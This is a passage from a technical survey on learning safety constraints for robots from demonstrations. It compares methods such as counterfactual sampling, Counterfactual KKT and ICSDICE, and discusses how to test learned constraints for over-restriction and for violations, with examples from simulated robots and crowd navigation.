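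A practitioner can choose the next task to fill such gaps. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the constraint and its own uncertainty at every point. The algorithm draws several plausible constraints from the model and finds the most uncertain point on the boundary of each. For each of these points, it picks a start and goal so that the demonstration should touch the point. In tests on a simulated vehicle, a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm, this recovered the constraints more accurately than choosing starts and goals at random.

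The method depends on a demonstrator who can perform the requested task safely and has a reason to take a route that reveals something about the constraint. If the third bridge leads to an empty field, nobody will cross it on an ordinary errand, so adding more such tasks won't show whether it is safe. Offering a reward for reaching the field would make the demonstrator's refusal informative, but only if the demonstrator already knows whether the bridge is safe.

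## Using the better-paying trajectories the demonstrator declined

A demonstrator's refusal can be informative even if nobody designs a task to provoke it. Suppose a safe demonstration earns as much reward as the constraint permits. Then any available trajectory that earns more, called a counterfactual trajectory here, must break the constraint somewhere. A trajectory is available if it starts and ends in the same places as the demonstration and respects the limits the learner already knows, such as the robot's top speed.

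In the four-route example, a single trip by B, which takes three steps, makes route A a counterfactual because A takes only two. The learner forbids A's middle state, the only one that could explain why the demonstrator avoided A. Route D takes eight steps, so the trip by B gives no reason to forbid D. Because the inference treats the demonstrator as a perfect optimiser, it needs only one trip to reach the conclusion that the maximum-entropy model needed about three trips to establish.

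### Sampling cheaper trajectories

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* turned this inference into an algorithm. It works with costs instead of rewards, so its counterfactuals are trajectories with a lower cost than the demonstration. It finds them by hit-and-run sampling, which starts from one lower-cost trajectory, alters it by a random distance in a random direction without leaving the set of lower-cost trajectories, and repeats. Over time the samples spread evenly across that set.

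The algorithm then divides the space into cells and looks for an assignment of 0 (safe) or 1 (forbidden) to each cell that meets two conditions:

- Every cell that a demonstration enters is 0.
- Every sampled trajectory enters at least one cell marked 1.

An integer-programming solver finds such an assignment. The second condition is weak for long trajectories. If a sampled trajectory crosses 12 cells and both ends are known to be safe, at least one of the ten cells in between must be forbidden. That eliminates only one of the 1,024 possible combinations of safe and forbidden cells. If the sampler changes a single point of the demonstration, the new point must be the forbidden one, which eliminates half of the combinations. The algorithm therefore samples short detours from pieces of each demonstration where it can.

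Even so, some cells stay ambiguous. In the small test that ended with three possible constraints, at least one of two cells had to be forbidden. The method could not tell whether it was one, the other or both, because no task had a higher-reward trajectory through only one of them.

### What the method can prove

To find out which cells must be forbidden, the algorithm sets each cell to 0 in turn and uses the solver to look for a consistent assignment. If there is none, the cell is forbidden under every explanation of the data.

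This proof works only at the edge of the forbidden region. To prove that a particular state is forbidden, the learner has to know that every other state on the trajectory is safe, so the forbidden state must lie within one time step of a safe one. Deeper states can't be proved forbidden, however many demonstrations the learner has. A robot that can't cross the edge can't reach them either, but the proven edge often has gaps. When the demonstrator minimizes path length, the straight side of an obstacle is hard to prove forbidden, because no shorter path enters it at just one point.

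The grid can also make the proof wrong. The algorithm checks a continuous trajectory only at certain moments, so the trajectory may cross a forbidden cell between two checks, and the solver then marks another cell as forbidden. In a test with a simulated car, the algorithm's proof wrongly classified a cluster of safe cells near the obstacle as forbidden. The sampled trajectories had cut through the obstacle and used the time they saved to detour through the cluster. Checking at least one point in every cell that a trajectory crosses prevents this error, provided that no cell is partly safe and partly forbidden.

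Labelling cells that are neither demonstrated nor proved forbidden requires a further assumption. The researchers added a preference for neighbouring cells to have the same label, which improved the recovered shapes but carries no guarantee.

### Assuming a shape

A grid becomes unmanageable when the constraint depends on many variables. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) instead describes the forbidden region with shapes such as boxes and solves for their positions and sizes. Assuming a shape lets the learner prove whether some states are safe even when they appear in no trajectory. Suppose a robot must keep a cup's tilt between two unknown limits, and demonstrators have tilted it 10 degrees to the left and 10 degrees to the right. Every tilt in between is safe, because no pair of limits could allow both extremes and forbid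 something between them.

These proofs hold only if the assumed shape is right. In one test the forbidden region was a U, which takes three boxes to describe. After two demonstrations, two boxes were enough to fit the data, but they covered some safe ground. The third demonstration forced the algorithm to add a third box, which removed the error.

Demonstrations alone can't show how many boxes are enough, because part of the constraint may never have affected a demonstrator. Chou and colleagues prove that a number known to be too large is safe, although the learner can then prove less. A practitioner who is unsure of the shape should therefore allow more boxes than seem necessary.

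### Labelling only the suspicious states

Peng and Billard borrow from positive-unlabelled learning, a branch of machine learning for data in which some examples are labelled positive and the rest are unlabelled. They treat the demonstrated states as positive examples and the states on higher-reward trajectories as unlabelled. Their method needs neither a grid nor an assumed shape.

The method marks the unlabelled states beyond the distance threshold as forbidden, then trains a neural network to separate them from the demonstrated states. It leaves the other unlabelled states out of training, except the one in each trajectory that is closest to those already marked. It includes that state because the true boundary may be closer to the demonstrations than the threshold allows.

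This avoids the conflicting updates that Anwar and colleagues' method makes to states that both the demonstrator and the learner visit. In a two-dimensional test, that method classified some demonstrated states as forbidden.

Peng and Billard also store the forbidden examples from every round, so that the network keeps classifying a region as forbidden after the learner stops visiting it. But if the method ever marks a safe state far from the demonstrations as forbidden, that state remains a forbidden example in every later round.

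They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a goal without touching tall cylinders. With ten demonstrations, the resulting policy broke the true constraint on 0.47% of steps. The network identified 94.2% of the forbidden region, but only 47.6% of what it forbade violated the true constraint, and the violation rate does not measure these needless prohibitions.

In another test, the hidden constraint limited the arm's speed in each direction. With 30 demonstrations, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions (the volume they share divided by the volume that either covers) was 0.87, against 0.77 for the method of Anwar and colleagues. The resulting policy broke the limit on 3.5% of steps, against 28.1% for the policy from Anwar and colleagues' method.

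Peng and Billard set the distance threshold for a simulated half-cheetah with 18 state variables by guessing that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were forbidden. A practitioner who doesn't know the constraint may have no basis for such a guess.

*Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) replaces the distance threshold with an adjustable cut-off on a classifier's score. It trains the classifier to separate demonstrated states from unlabelled ones, and forbids states that score below the cut-off. With equal amounts of both kinds of data, a cut-off of 0.5 forbids any state that the learner visits more often than the demonstrator does, while a cut-off of 0.2 forbids only those it visits more than four times as often. Lowering the cut-off therefore protects states that the demonstrator visited rarely,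 but not states that the demonstrator never visited, because a perfect classifier scores those 0.

### Finding counterfactuals in a fixed dataset

The methods so far need a simulator, or at least a model of the robot, to try out forbidden trajectories. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) looks for counterfactuals in recorded data instead. Its method, ICSDICE, estimates how often policies that earn more reward than the expert would visit different states and actions. It infers the constraint from those estimates and favours sparse constraints, which forbid little.

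This is safe during training because the learner never acts. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that ICSDICE needs a second dataset from policies that may have broken the constraint. Somebody or something has to produce that behaviour, which may be what the project is meant to prevent.

### Counterfactual KKT

Zhang and colleagues generate the counterfactuals inside a learned model, so that nobody has to execute them. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, works as follows:

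1. Train a network on the safe demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and control.
2. Pick a stretch of 24 consecutive demonstrated steps. Starting from its first state, add random noise to the expert's controls and let the network predict where each altered sequence leads. The method tries 64 altered sequences per stretch.
3. Score each sequence by its reward over the 24 steps plus an estimate of the reward still to come from its final state. Score the expert's own controls in the same way, in the same model.
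4. Keep every altered sequence that scores higher than the expert's.
5. Train a constraint network, whose output is positive for forbidden states and negative or zero for allowed ones. Push its average output along each kept sequence above a positive margin, and keep its output on demonstrated steps from rising above zero.

The estimate in step 3 prevents short-sighted choices. A walking robot that lunges forward might gain reward at first and then fall, so a score based on 24 steps alone would favour the lunge.

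The KKT part of the name refers to the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe a constrained optimum. When a robot is pressed against a wall with its goal on the other side, the reward pulls it forward and the wall pushes back with equal force. Away from the wall nothing pushes back, so there should be no unbalanced pull on an optimal robot. If the known reward and dynamics leave an unbalanced pull at a demonstrated step, there is probably a constraint boundary there. The method adds a penalty for such imbalances. It applies the conditions to each step separately because a version that linked the steps was numerically unstable.

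The noise is larger than "near the demonstrations" suggests. In the robot tests its standard deviation was 2, while the controls range only from −1 to 1. Even where the expert's control is zero, about 62% of the altered controls end up at −1 or 1. The model must therefore predict the effects of controls that the expert may never have used. Zhang and colleagues list its accuracy away from the demonstrations as a limitation.

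### Why a higher score implies a violation

Lemma 1 in their paper justifies step 4 under ideal conditions. The model must be exact, and the estimate of future reward must equal V\*, the most reward that any safe continuation could collect from a state. If no safe continuation exists, V\* is minus infinity. The demonstration must also be globally optimal, meaning that no safe trajectory earns more. The proof has four steps:

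1. Since the whole demonstration is the best safe trajectory, the part after any given moment is the best safe way to continue from there. The expert's score therefore equals the reward the expert actually went on to collect.
2. Suppose an altered sequence obeys the constraint at every one of its steps. If its final state has no safe continuation, its score is minus infinity, so it can't beat the expert.
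3. If there is a safe continuation, attach the best one to the altered sequence. The result is a safe trajectory from the same starting state, and its reward equals the altered sequence's score.
4. No safe trajectory earns more than the expert's, so the altered sequence can't have the higher score. Any sequence that does must break the constraint at one or more of its steps.

Global optimality is the first of these assumptions to fail in practice, because the method is meant for demonstrations that are only locally optimal. Suppose a demonstrator walks to the left of a pillar although the way round the right is shorter and equally safe. The left route is locally optimal because small changes don't improve it. But the right route is better, so the method treats that safe ground as forbidden.

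Zhang and colleagues' test mazes don't meet the condition either. Their experts follow the shortest path on a grid with a simple tracking controller, but the reward depends on the distance to the goal at every step. If the controller drives below top speed, an altered sequence could get more reward by following the same safe path faster.

The estimate of future reward is a second weak point. It comes from a network trained only on expert states, all of which have safe continuations, so the network never learns to give a very low value to a state that has none. A car may drive towards a wall for 24 steps without touching it and reach a point where it can no longer stop. The method would reject this sequence if it used the true V\*, but it may accept it with the learned estimate. It would then forbid the approach to the wall as well as the collision, as the game of Kim and colleagues does.

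Zhang and colleagues don't expect the conditions to hold exactly, so they checked the kept sequences against the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks. Between 92% and 100% of the sequences contained at least one forbidden state. In the half-cheetah task, where the forbidden area lies behind the starting point, no sequence broke the constraint at the first step, but 83% did at the last.

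These percentages don't show how much of the accuracy comes from comparing scores. In one of the ant tasks, every state in every kept sequence was forbidden, from the first step on. Strong random controls might produce violations there regardless of score. Zhang and colleagues compared the kept sequences with a dataset of suboptimal behaviour, in which violations were less common, but not with the rejected sequences.

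### Results in mazes

The mazes contained forbidden regions of four shapes. Counterfactual KKT received about 30,000 safe expert steps per maze, and ICSDICE also received 7,000 steps that could include violations. The average overlap with the true forbidden region was 0.707 for Counterfactual KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE. The gap was largest for a disk-shaped region (0.815 versus 0.428) and smallest in a maze called Wide (0.724 versus 0.600).

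To compute the overlap, Zhang and colleagues marked the 15% of cells with the highest scores as forbidden for every method. This puts methods with different scales on an equal footing, but the test then measures only how well each method ranks the cells, and can't penalize one for choosing too large an area. A practitioner wouldn't know that 15% was about right. If only 10% of the cells were truly forbidden, even a perfect ranking would score no more than 0.67.

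They then planned routes from 20 starting points using each learned constraint. The table gives average results for two mazes. IQ-Learn imitates the expert without learning an explicit constraint.

| Method | Wide: starts that reached the goal | Wide: steps in violation | Zigzag: starts that reached the goal | Zigzag: steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with the true constraint | 19.0 | 3.2% | 20.0 | 6.0% |
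| IQ-Learn | 5.0 | 0.1% | 7.0 | 8.6% |
| ICSDICE | 18.3 | 20.0% | 17.3 | 20.9% |
| Counterfactual KKT | 17.7 | 8.5% | 18.7 | 9.3% |

Even when the planner knows the constraint, the robot occasionally breaks it by clipping corners while following the planned route. Imitation had the lowest violation rate in Wide, at one step in a thousand, but it reached the goal from only 5 of the 20 starts. In a third maze, it broke the constraint on 12.4% of steps.

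Counterfactual KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE in all four mazes, although the results in Wide varied a lot between runs.

### Results on simulated robots

The robot tasks use up to 27 state variables. Each method learned a constraint from 50,000 expert steps, and ICSDICE also had 200,000 steps from suboptimal policies. The table shows the average number of violations per 1,000 steps. The last two columns give the share of the suboptimal steps that the true constraint allows and the share that Counterfactual KKT allows.

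| Robot and forbidden behaviour | ICSDICE violations | Counterfactual KKT violations | Truly allowed | Allowed by Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, moving forward too fast | 87.5 | 2.8 | 77% | 68% |
| Ant, turning four joints too fast | 82.3 | 15.3 | 63% | 53% |
| Hopper, bending its foot too far | 110.6 | 17.6 | 45% | 24% |
| Half-cheetah, going too far back | 83.0 | 54.3 | 51% | 36% |
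| Walker, moving forward too fast | 170.1 | 74.3 | 26% | 20% |

Violations fell on all five tasks, by 34.6% to 96.8%. The smallest fall, on the half-cheetah, is less convincing than the others because the difference of about 29 violations is smaller than either method's standard deviation across its ten runs. Reward rose on the hopper and on the ant with the joint limit, and fell on the other three tasks.

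The last two columns show that counterfactual KKT was too restrictive. It allowed fewer steps than the true constraint on every task, and about half as many on the hopper. This partly explains its low violation counts.

The claim that the method needs no unsafe data also applies only to learning the constraint. Every method trained its final policy on the suboptimal steps too, after filtering them with the learned constraint.

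Zhang and colleagues also trained the constraint network on only parts of the objective. With the counterfactuals alone, it allowed none of the suboptimal steps on any task, because nothing in the training lowered its output. The KKT terms alone made the constraint too loose on four of the five tasks. A third version, which kept the counterfactuals and the rule that demonstrated steps are safe but dropped the other KKT terms, allowed 1% to 15% of the suboptimal steps, close to the forbid-unseen rule. So although counterfactuals are good evidence of where the demonstrator refused to go, a network trained to separate them from the demonstrations can still forbid nearly everything else.

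When the form of the constraint is known, the method can use the optimality conditions without counterfactuals. It placed the half-cheetah's rear limit at −2.98 from a single demonstration, against a true limit of −3. It placed the ant's limit at −2.05, which forbids almost one unit of safe ground. ICSDICE, given the same form, placed the ant's limit at −3.99, which allows almost one unit of forbidden ground.

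### How a safe trajectory becomes a false alarm

The learner cannot reliably infer that a trajectory violates a constraint from its higher reward if the demonstrator is suboptimal or the learner has the wrong reward function. In either case, a safe trajectory can appear to have a higher reward than the demonstrated one.

In the four-route example, three of the ten trips took route C, which has four steps. If the learner treats those trips as optimal, the three-step route B becomes a counterfactual and must contain a forbidden state. But the demonstrator also used B, so every state on it is safe. No constraint satisfies both conditions, so the solver finds no solution.

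The usual remedy is a margin. If a demonstration may cost up to 1 + δ times as much as the best safe trajectory, only trajectories that cost less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ count as counterfactuals. Trips by C take a third more steps than trips by B, so δ must be at least 1/3. For a trip by B, the cut-off is then 3 ÷ (4/3) = 2.25 steps, and A, with two steps, still counts. At δ = 0.5 the cut-off is 2, so A no longer counts and the learner loses its only evidence. A larger margin reduces false alarms but can make the learner miss real constraints.

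*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* used a gradual margin in a test where people steered a simulated car around an obstacle. It treated any trajectory with less than 90% of the demonstration's cost as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, the probability of being unsafe fell steadily to zero, so a trajectory with 95% of the cost had a 50% chance of being unsafe. The recovered constraint had the largest error of all the paper's experiments.

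The sign of the reward matters when the margin is a percentage. Peng and Billard multiply the learner's reward by 1 − δ before comparing it with the demonstration's, which makes the test stricter if rewards are positive. But in their reaching tasks the reward is minus the path length, so the formula as printed makes the test looser. With δ = 0.25, a four-step path has an adjusted reward of −3, which matches a three-step demonstration, so the four-step path counts as suspicious even though it is longer. Dividing by 1 − δ instead makes the test stricter when rewards are negative.

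No margin fully protects against a wrong reward, because the error can be of any size. In the earlier example of the noisy road, a single trip by B would be enough to forbid A.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of an imperfect reward by replacing the true one with a neural network trained to predict it. Violations rose on all five robot tasks, from 15.3 to 89.4 per 1,000 steps on the ant with the joint limit. The KKT conditions depend on how the reward changes with small movements, and a network can get this wrong even when it predicts the reward accurately. Training the network to match those changes as well reduced violations on the ant task to 67.0, but that requires the true reward, which a practitioner with only an imperfect reward doesn't have.

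Some false alarms can be detected. If a supposed counterfactual passes only through demonstrated states, either the reward or the assumption about the demonstrator must be wrong. When no constraint fits all the trajectories, Chou and colleagues' solver discards as few conflicting ones as possible. If it discards many, a practitioner should check the reward before trusting the constraint.

A false alarm about an uncovered state, such as the noisy road, produces no such conflict, so the practitioner still has to ask the demonstrator about it.

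## Testing a learned constraint for over-restriction and for violations

Demonstrations don't show whether a learned constraint needlessly forbids a state nobody visited or permits a dangerous state nobody had a reason to approach, so a practitioner has to test for both errors. The first and easiest test is to compare the learned constraint with the true one in a simulator where the true constraint is known. The next is to train an agent under the learned constraint and measure its reward and violations on the demonstrated task. The practitioner then repeats those measurements with a new reward, a new agent body and new dynamics, preferably changing one at a time.

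### Comparing the constraint with a known truth

The share of safe states that a learned constraint forbids measures over-restriction, and the share of unsafe states that it allows indicates the risk of violations. Overall accuracy can't replace these measures, because a constraint that allows everything is 95% accurate if 5% of states are unsafe.

In the four-route example, the demonstrator uses B and C, and A is forbidden. Each rule's score depends on whether D is safe.

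| Truth about D | Rule | Safe states forbidden | Unsafe states allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Forbid-unseen | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Safe | Minimal-constraint | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Unsafe | Forbid-unseen | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Unsafe | Minimal-constraint | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Forbidding every undemonstrated state works perfectly in a simulator where all those states are dangerous, while inferring the smallest constraint works perfectly in one where every state the demonstrator had no reason to visit is safe. The simulator's designer may therefore unintentionally decide the result. A fair test includes both safe and dangerous states that the demonstrator had no reason to visit.

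In their benchmark, Liu and colleagues compared learned constraint maps with the true ones on a seven-by-seven grid with four layouts of forbidden cells. They tested four learning methods, and in most settings the learned constraint was larger than the true one. Two of the methods included a term meant to keep the constraint small, but it had limited effect. Three of the four still produced a policy that matched the demonstrator's well, so they would have passed a test of behaviour alone.

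The practitioner also has to decide which states count as truly forbidden. As Qadri and colleagues showed, a learner with good coverage forbids both the states where failure has happened and those from which it is inevitable. Suppose an obstacle covers 100 cells, and a sluggish robot that enters any of 50 neighbouring cells can no longer avoid it. A perfect learner forbids all 150 cells, but only 67% of its prohibitions count as correct if the comparison set leaves out the 50 neighbouring cells.

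Qadri and colleagues computed the full set for their simulated vehicle by running a numerical solver on a 200 × 200 × 200 grid covering position and heading. This is practical for a state of three numbers, but a grid that fine is infeasible for a robot whose state has a hundred.

### Reward and violations on the demonstrated task

Where no map is possible, the practitioner has to run agents and measure their reward and violations. Anwar and colleagues measured the reward an agent earned in an environment that ends the run at the first violation, and the average number of violations per step. Liu and colleagues measured the share of runs that contained a violation and the reward collected before one occurred. The two violation figures aren't comparable, because an agent that breaks the constraint on 0.1% of its steps, independently at random, does so at least once in 63% of 1,000-step runs.

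The benchmark includes two reference agents that make the results easier to interpret. One ignores the constraint. If that agent never violates it, the task can't test a learned constraint. The other knows the true constraint, so its violations show how many to expect from policy training alone.

The table gives the benchmark's results, with the violation rate first and the reward second. The variational method learns a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single constraint and requires the agent to satisfy every constraint it samples.

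| Task | GAIL variant | Plain classifier | Anwar and colleagues | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0% / 3,478 | 47% / 870 | 40% / 3,025 | 0% / 3,806 |
| Ant | 0% / 7,214 | 0% / 11,956 | 0% / 8,546 | 2% / 13,670 |
| Pendulum on a cart | 100% / 0.85 | 58% / 5.73 | 73% / 1.02 | 39% / 6.64 |
| Walker | 0% / 28 | 0% / 49 | 19% / 127 | 7% / 93 |
| Swimmer | 42% / 578 | 84% / 142 | 88% / 64 | 59% / 191 |
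| Highway, speed limit | 14% / −19.1 | 33% / −0.3 | 31% / 1.0 | 24% / −0.9 |
| Highway, minimum gap | 19% / −17.0 | 33% / 3.8 | 41% / 2.2 | 31% / 4.6 |

No method was best throughout, and the results varied a lot between runs. On the ant, all four methods almost never broke the constraint, but their rewards ranged from 7,214 to 13,670. On the walker, the GAIL variant never broke the constraint but earned less than a quarter of the reward of Anwar and colleagues' method, which broke it in 19% of runs. Comparing violations alone would have favored the GAIL variant, even though its agent hardly walked.

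The pendulum task was hard because the strip that is both safe and high-reward is only 0.005 units wide. The cart receives a reward of 1 per step once it is 0.01 units to the left of the centre, and the forbidden region begins at 0.015. No method averaged a total reward of 10, which a cart would have received by staying on the low-reward right-hand side for all 100 steps.

Some of the benchmark's other findings show how a strict constraint can be mistaken for a well-learned one. When Liu and colleagues added moderate noise to the robots' movements, two of the methods learned stricter constraints and so violated the true constraint less often. When they imposed the speed limit and the minimum gap together on the highway, violations stayed about the same but reward fell sharply.

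Later methods have reduced violations but not eliminated them. Counterfactual KKT, from 2026, broke the true constraint on 0.3% to 7.4% of steps in its five robot tasks, which used different constraints. In all five tasks, reward would again draw an agent that doesn't know the constraint into the forbidden region, so these figures leave out any violations in places that offer no reward.

In the four-route example, more testing on the same task doesn't help much. Closing D as well as A hardly changes the agent's average trip, as calculated earlier. If D is dangerous, an agent under the minimal-constraint rule would take it on about one trip in 200, so a test of 100 trips would show no violation 61% of the time. An agent that always takes the best permitted route would choose B on every trip under either rule, so no number of test trips could reveal which rule had produced its constraint.

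### A new errand

The two agents behave differently when the destination changes. Suppose route B to the new destination takes six steps, C takes seven and D takes two. Each agent keeps the constraint it learned for the old destination, so both still avoid A.

| Route | Length | Share of trips, minimal-constraint | Share of trips, forbid-unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 | 1.8% | 73.1% |
| C | 7 | 0.7% | 26.9% |
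| D | 2 | 97.6% | 0 |
| Average steps | | 2.1 | 6.3 |

If D is safe, the forbid-unseen agent makes a trip three times as long as necessary. If D is dangerous, the minimal-constraint agent breaks the constraint on 98% of its trips, about 200 times as often as on the old errand.

The ten demonstrations barely changed the probability that D was forbidden, and the new errand came with no demonstrations. The agent is confident about D because the constraint records it as allowed, just as it does B, although a demonstrator used B seven times. A practitioner can detect the problem without knowing whether D is safe, by measuring how much of the new behaviour takes place in uncovered states. Here that is 98% of trips, compared with 0.5% on the old errand.

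A new place can cause the same failure as a new goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) simulates an engineer who writes a reward for a robot instead of demonstrating the task. The robot should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The engineer develops the reward on maps that are 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the robot works on maps where 5% of the cells are lava. The reward doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that takes it literally drives through the lava if that is the shortest way.

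On maps without lava, a reward that punishes lava heavily and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour. So the engineer would not have mentioned lava whether or not it should be avoided, just as there would have been no trips through D whether or not D was forbidden.

Their method treats the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wants, interpreted in the setting where she wrote it. The written reward produces some behaviour on the training maps, and a candidate for the true reward becomes more probable if that behaviour scores well under it. The value of lava never affects that behaviour, so the robot remains as uncertain about it as at the start. The robot then draws several candidate rewards and plans for the worst case among them. If the candidates value a lava cell at −5, 0 and +5, it plans as though each cell has a reward of −5, and it goes round unless the detour would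 lose more reward than crossing the lava.

The experiments measured the share of runs that entered lava. Robots using this method reliably avoided lava when they had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, while the literal robot did not. In a harder version, each terrain produced 50 noisy numbers instead. The method still worked well when the engineer's reward was a simple function of those numbers. All the robots did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained to recognise only dirt, grass and targets, because it had to label lava as one of those three and sometimes labelled it a target.

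In another variation, two sensors gave matching readings for every cell on the training maps but different readings for lava, which one read as the target and the other as grass. The literal robot relied on one sensor and could enter the lava, while the robot using the paper's method went to the target that both sensors identified. A practitioner can test a learned constraint the same way, by separating two features that always occurred together in the demonstrations, such as a warning light and a closed door, and checking which one the constraint depends on.

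Planning for the worst has the same drawback as the forbid-unseen rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would also avoid a pot of gold if it had never seen one. The result also depends on what the robot compares its options with. If the starting position is worth zero under every candidate reward, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. In their tests, comparing options with the average behaviour on the training maps worked better, which they attribute to the similarity between those maps and the new ones.

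### A new body

Anwar and colleagues tested whether constraints learned from one robot are useful for others. They learned constraints from a simulated ant that must not go more than three units behind its starting point, then trained two new agents to obey them. The first, Point, is a simple robot that earns reward for circling anticlockwise ten units from the origin. About 40% of a full lap lies in the forbidden area. Because Point has no legs, they relearned the constraints for this test from the ant's position alone. The second agent is the same ant with two of its four legs disabled.

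With the constraint learned by Anwar and colleagues' method, both new agents performed as well as the demonstrator. The two baselines, the GAIL variant and the plain classifier, produced agents that never broke the true constraint but earned less reward than an agent trained to ignore it, even though that agent's runs ended at the first violation. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the baselines had forbidden too many state-action pairs.

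The GAIL variant had matched their method on the original ant, so the difference appeared only when the robot changed. But the Point test changes both the body and the reward, so it can't show which change caused the failure. The disabled ant keeps the same reward, so it better isolates the effect of changing the body.

The test also favored permissive constraints over strict ones. The only forbidden area was one that the original ant had an incentive to enter, so the test could not show whether a constraint allowed too much elsewhere. To look for violations that the constraint misses, a practitioner could add a second forbidden area on the circle, somewhere the ant would have gained little by visiting, and keep the same demonstrations.

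### When no route is permitted

Over-restriction usually reduces an agent's reward, but it can also leave the agent with no permitted action. If roadworks close B and C in the four-route example, the forbid-unseen agent has no permitted route, even if D is safe.

The freezing-robot problem is a well-known example of over-restriction in robot navigation. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how it occurs in crowds. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary and sometimes risky manoeuvres.

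It can arise when a robot meets a person in a corridor. Suppose the corridor is 3 metres wide, the person is walking down the middle towards the robot, and both are 0.6 metres wide. The planner allows for the person drifting up to 0.4 metres to either side for every second it looks ahead. If they are due to meet in two seconds, the person might occupy any part of a strip 2.2 metres wide. That leaves 0.4 metres on each side, which is too narrow for the robot, so it stops.

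With several people, the strips overlap and cover the corridor sooner. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) identifies this union of over-cautious predictions as one cause of freezing. The forbid-unseen rule can freeze an agent in the same way, because prohibitions that each look reasonable may together close every route.

According to the same paper, a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everybody is going, as long as its planner doesn't model how people and robots cooperate. For example, three people walking abreast may fill a corridor. A perfect forecast of their straight paths leaves no gap, even though they would move aside when they saw the robot coming.

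Trautman and Krause therefore have the planner account for cooperation by predicting the movements of the robot and the people together. A path can then count as open because people will make room for the robot. In the corridor, if the planner predicts that the person will step 0.3 metres to one side, the gap on the other side widens to 0.7 metres and the robot can pass with the same allowance for drift.

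*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent version of this remedy. A robot plans a path with a safety margin around each predicted human position. A simulator predicts how people would react to that plan, and conformal prediction, the threshold-setting method described earlier, uses those reactions to recompute the margins. The robot then replans with the new margins, and the cycle repeats. Huang and colleagues report that the method achieved a good balance between efficiency, consideration for people and reliable uncertainty estimates in simulated crowds.

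A constraint learner can't rely on this remedy when the thing it avoids is fixed. People may step aside as a robot approaches, but the third bridge doesn't become safer.

Loosening the constraint is another way to reduce over-restriction, but it can allow violations. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) compared three planners in a narrow corridor. The first enforced a hard minimum distance from people, the second used a control barrier function, and the third used a chance constraint, which tolerates a small probability of a breach.

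| Planner | One person: time | One person: closest approach | Several people: time | Several people: closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 16.8 s | 0.73 m | 17.2 s | 0.42 m |
| Control barrier function | 6.8 s | 0.89 m | 6.0 s | 0.28 m |
| Chance constraint | 7.2 s | 0.42 m | 16.4 s | 0.18 m |

The paper concludes that both alternatives beat the hard constraint on time, path length and distance from people. The figures support this for time, but with several people the hard constraint kept the robot farthest from them. The paper also reports that in closed spaces, when the planner allowed for uncertainty about people's movements, the hard constraint left no feasible path or led to a collision.

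A cautious planner doesn't always freeze. In *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), a planner that steers early around places where people are likely to walk had no collisions in 300 simulated trials. It took longer paths than a planner that considered only people's current positions. But path length alone can be misleading. In dense crowds, the simpler planner's paths were short partly because many of them ended in a collision.

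Average reward or distance can also mislead when testing a constraint, so a practitioner should count separately the runs that finish, the runs that end in a violation and the runs that make no progress. It also helps to count other kinds of harm. The highway benchmark required a gap of 20 metres between cars, and Liu and colleagues also tried 40 and 60 metres. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres in two seconds. At these larger gaps, even an agent that was given the constraint drove badly, because it often left the road to keep its distance. A test that counted only breaches of the gap would have missed these departures from the road.

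### New dynamics

Liu and colleagues state in their survey that learned constraints can generalise effectively across environments. Anwar and colleagues' test supports this for one boundary and two new bodies. Qadri and colleagues found that a constraint learned from a sluggish demonstrator partly describes the demonstrator, which limits the survey's claim.

A constraint transferred from a sluggish robot to an agile one is over-restrictive, as in the earlier example of the truck drivers and the car. It can also make the task impossible. If the car starts at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from the wall, it is already inside the region that the truck drivers' constraint forbids, so no policy can satisfy the constraint.

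Transfer in the other direction requires an agent that plans ahead, as the same example showed. If the agent does plan ahead, Qadri and colleagues expect no over-restriction when the constraint was learned from an extremely agile robot.

They predict over-restriction when a moderately agile robot's constraint passes to a less agile one, but their definitions don't support this. The constraint forbids states from which the faster robot's failure is inevitable, and the slower robot can't avoid failure from those states either. If the slower robot can stay safe indefinitely, it can do so without entering any of them. The borrowed constraint therefore takes away no state that the slower robot could have used.

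Existing tests can easily miss that a learned constraint depends on the robot's dynamics. Qadri and colleagues note that work on constraint learning commonly uses agile systems, for which nearly every state from which failure is inevitable is already a failure. In their experiment, one vehicle could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units and the other by only 0.7. The learned constraint around the same circular obstacle was visibly larger for the less agile vehicle. A practitioner whose simulated robot can stop almost instantly would not see this difference, and might wrongly conclude that the constraint describes only the obstacle.

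Applying a learned constraint to a body more agile than the demonstrator's is a useful test. If the agent never breaks the true constraint but earns less reward than an agent that knows it, the learned constraint is too strict for that body. The location of the needless prohibitions suggests the cause. If they form a border around known dangers, on the side from which the robot approaches, they probably come from the demonstrator's dynamics. If they lie in open ground that the demonstrator never visited, they probably come from a lack of coverage.

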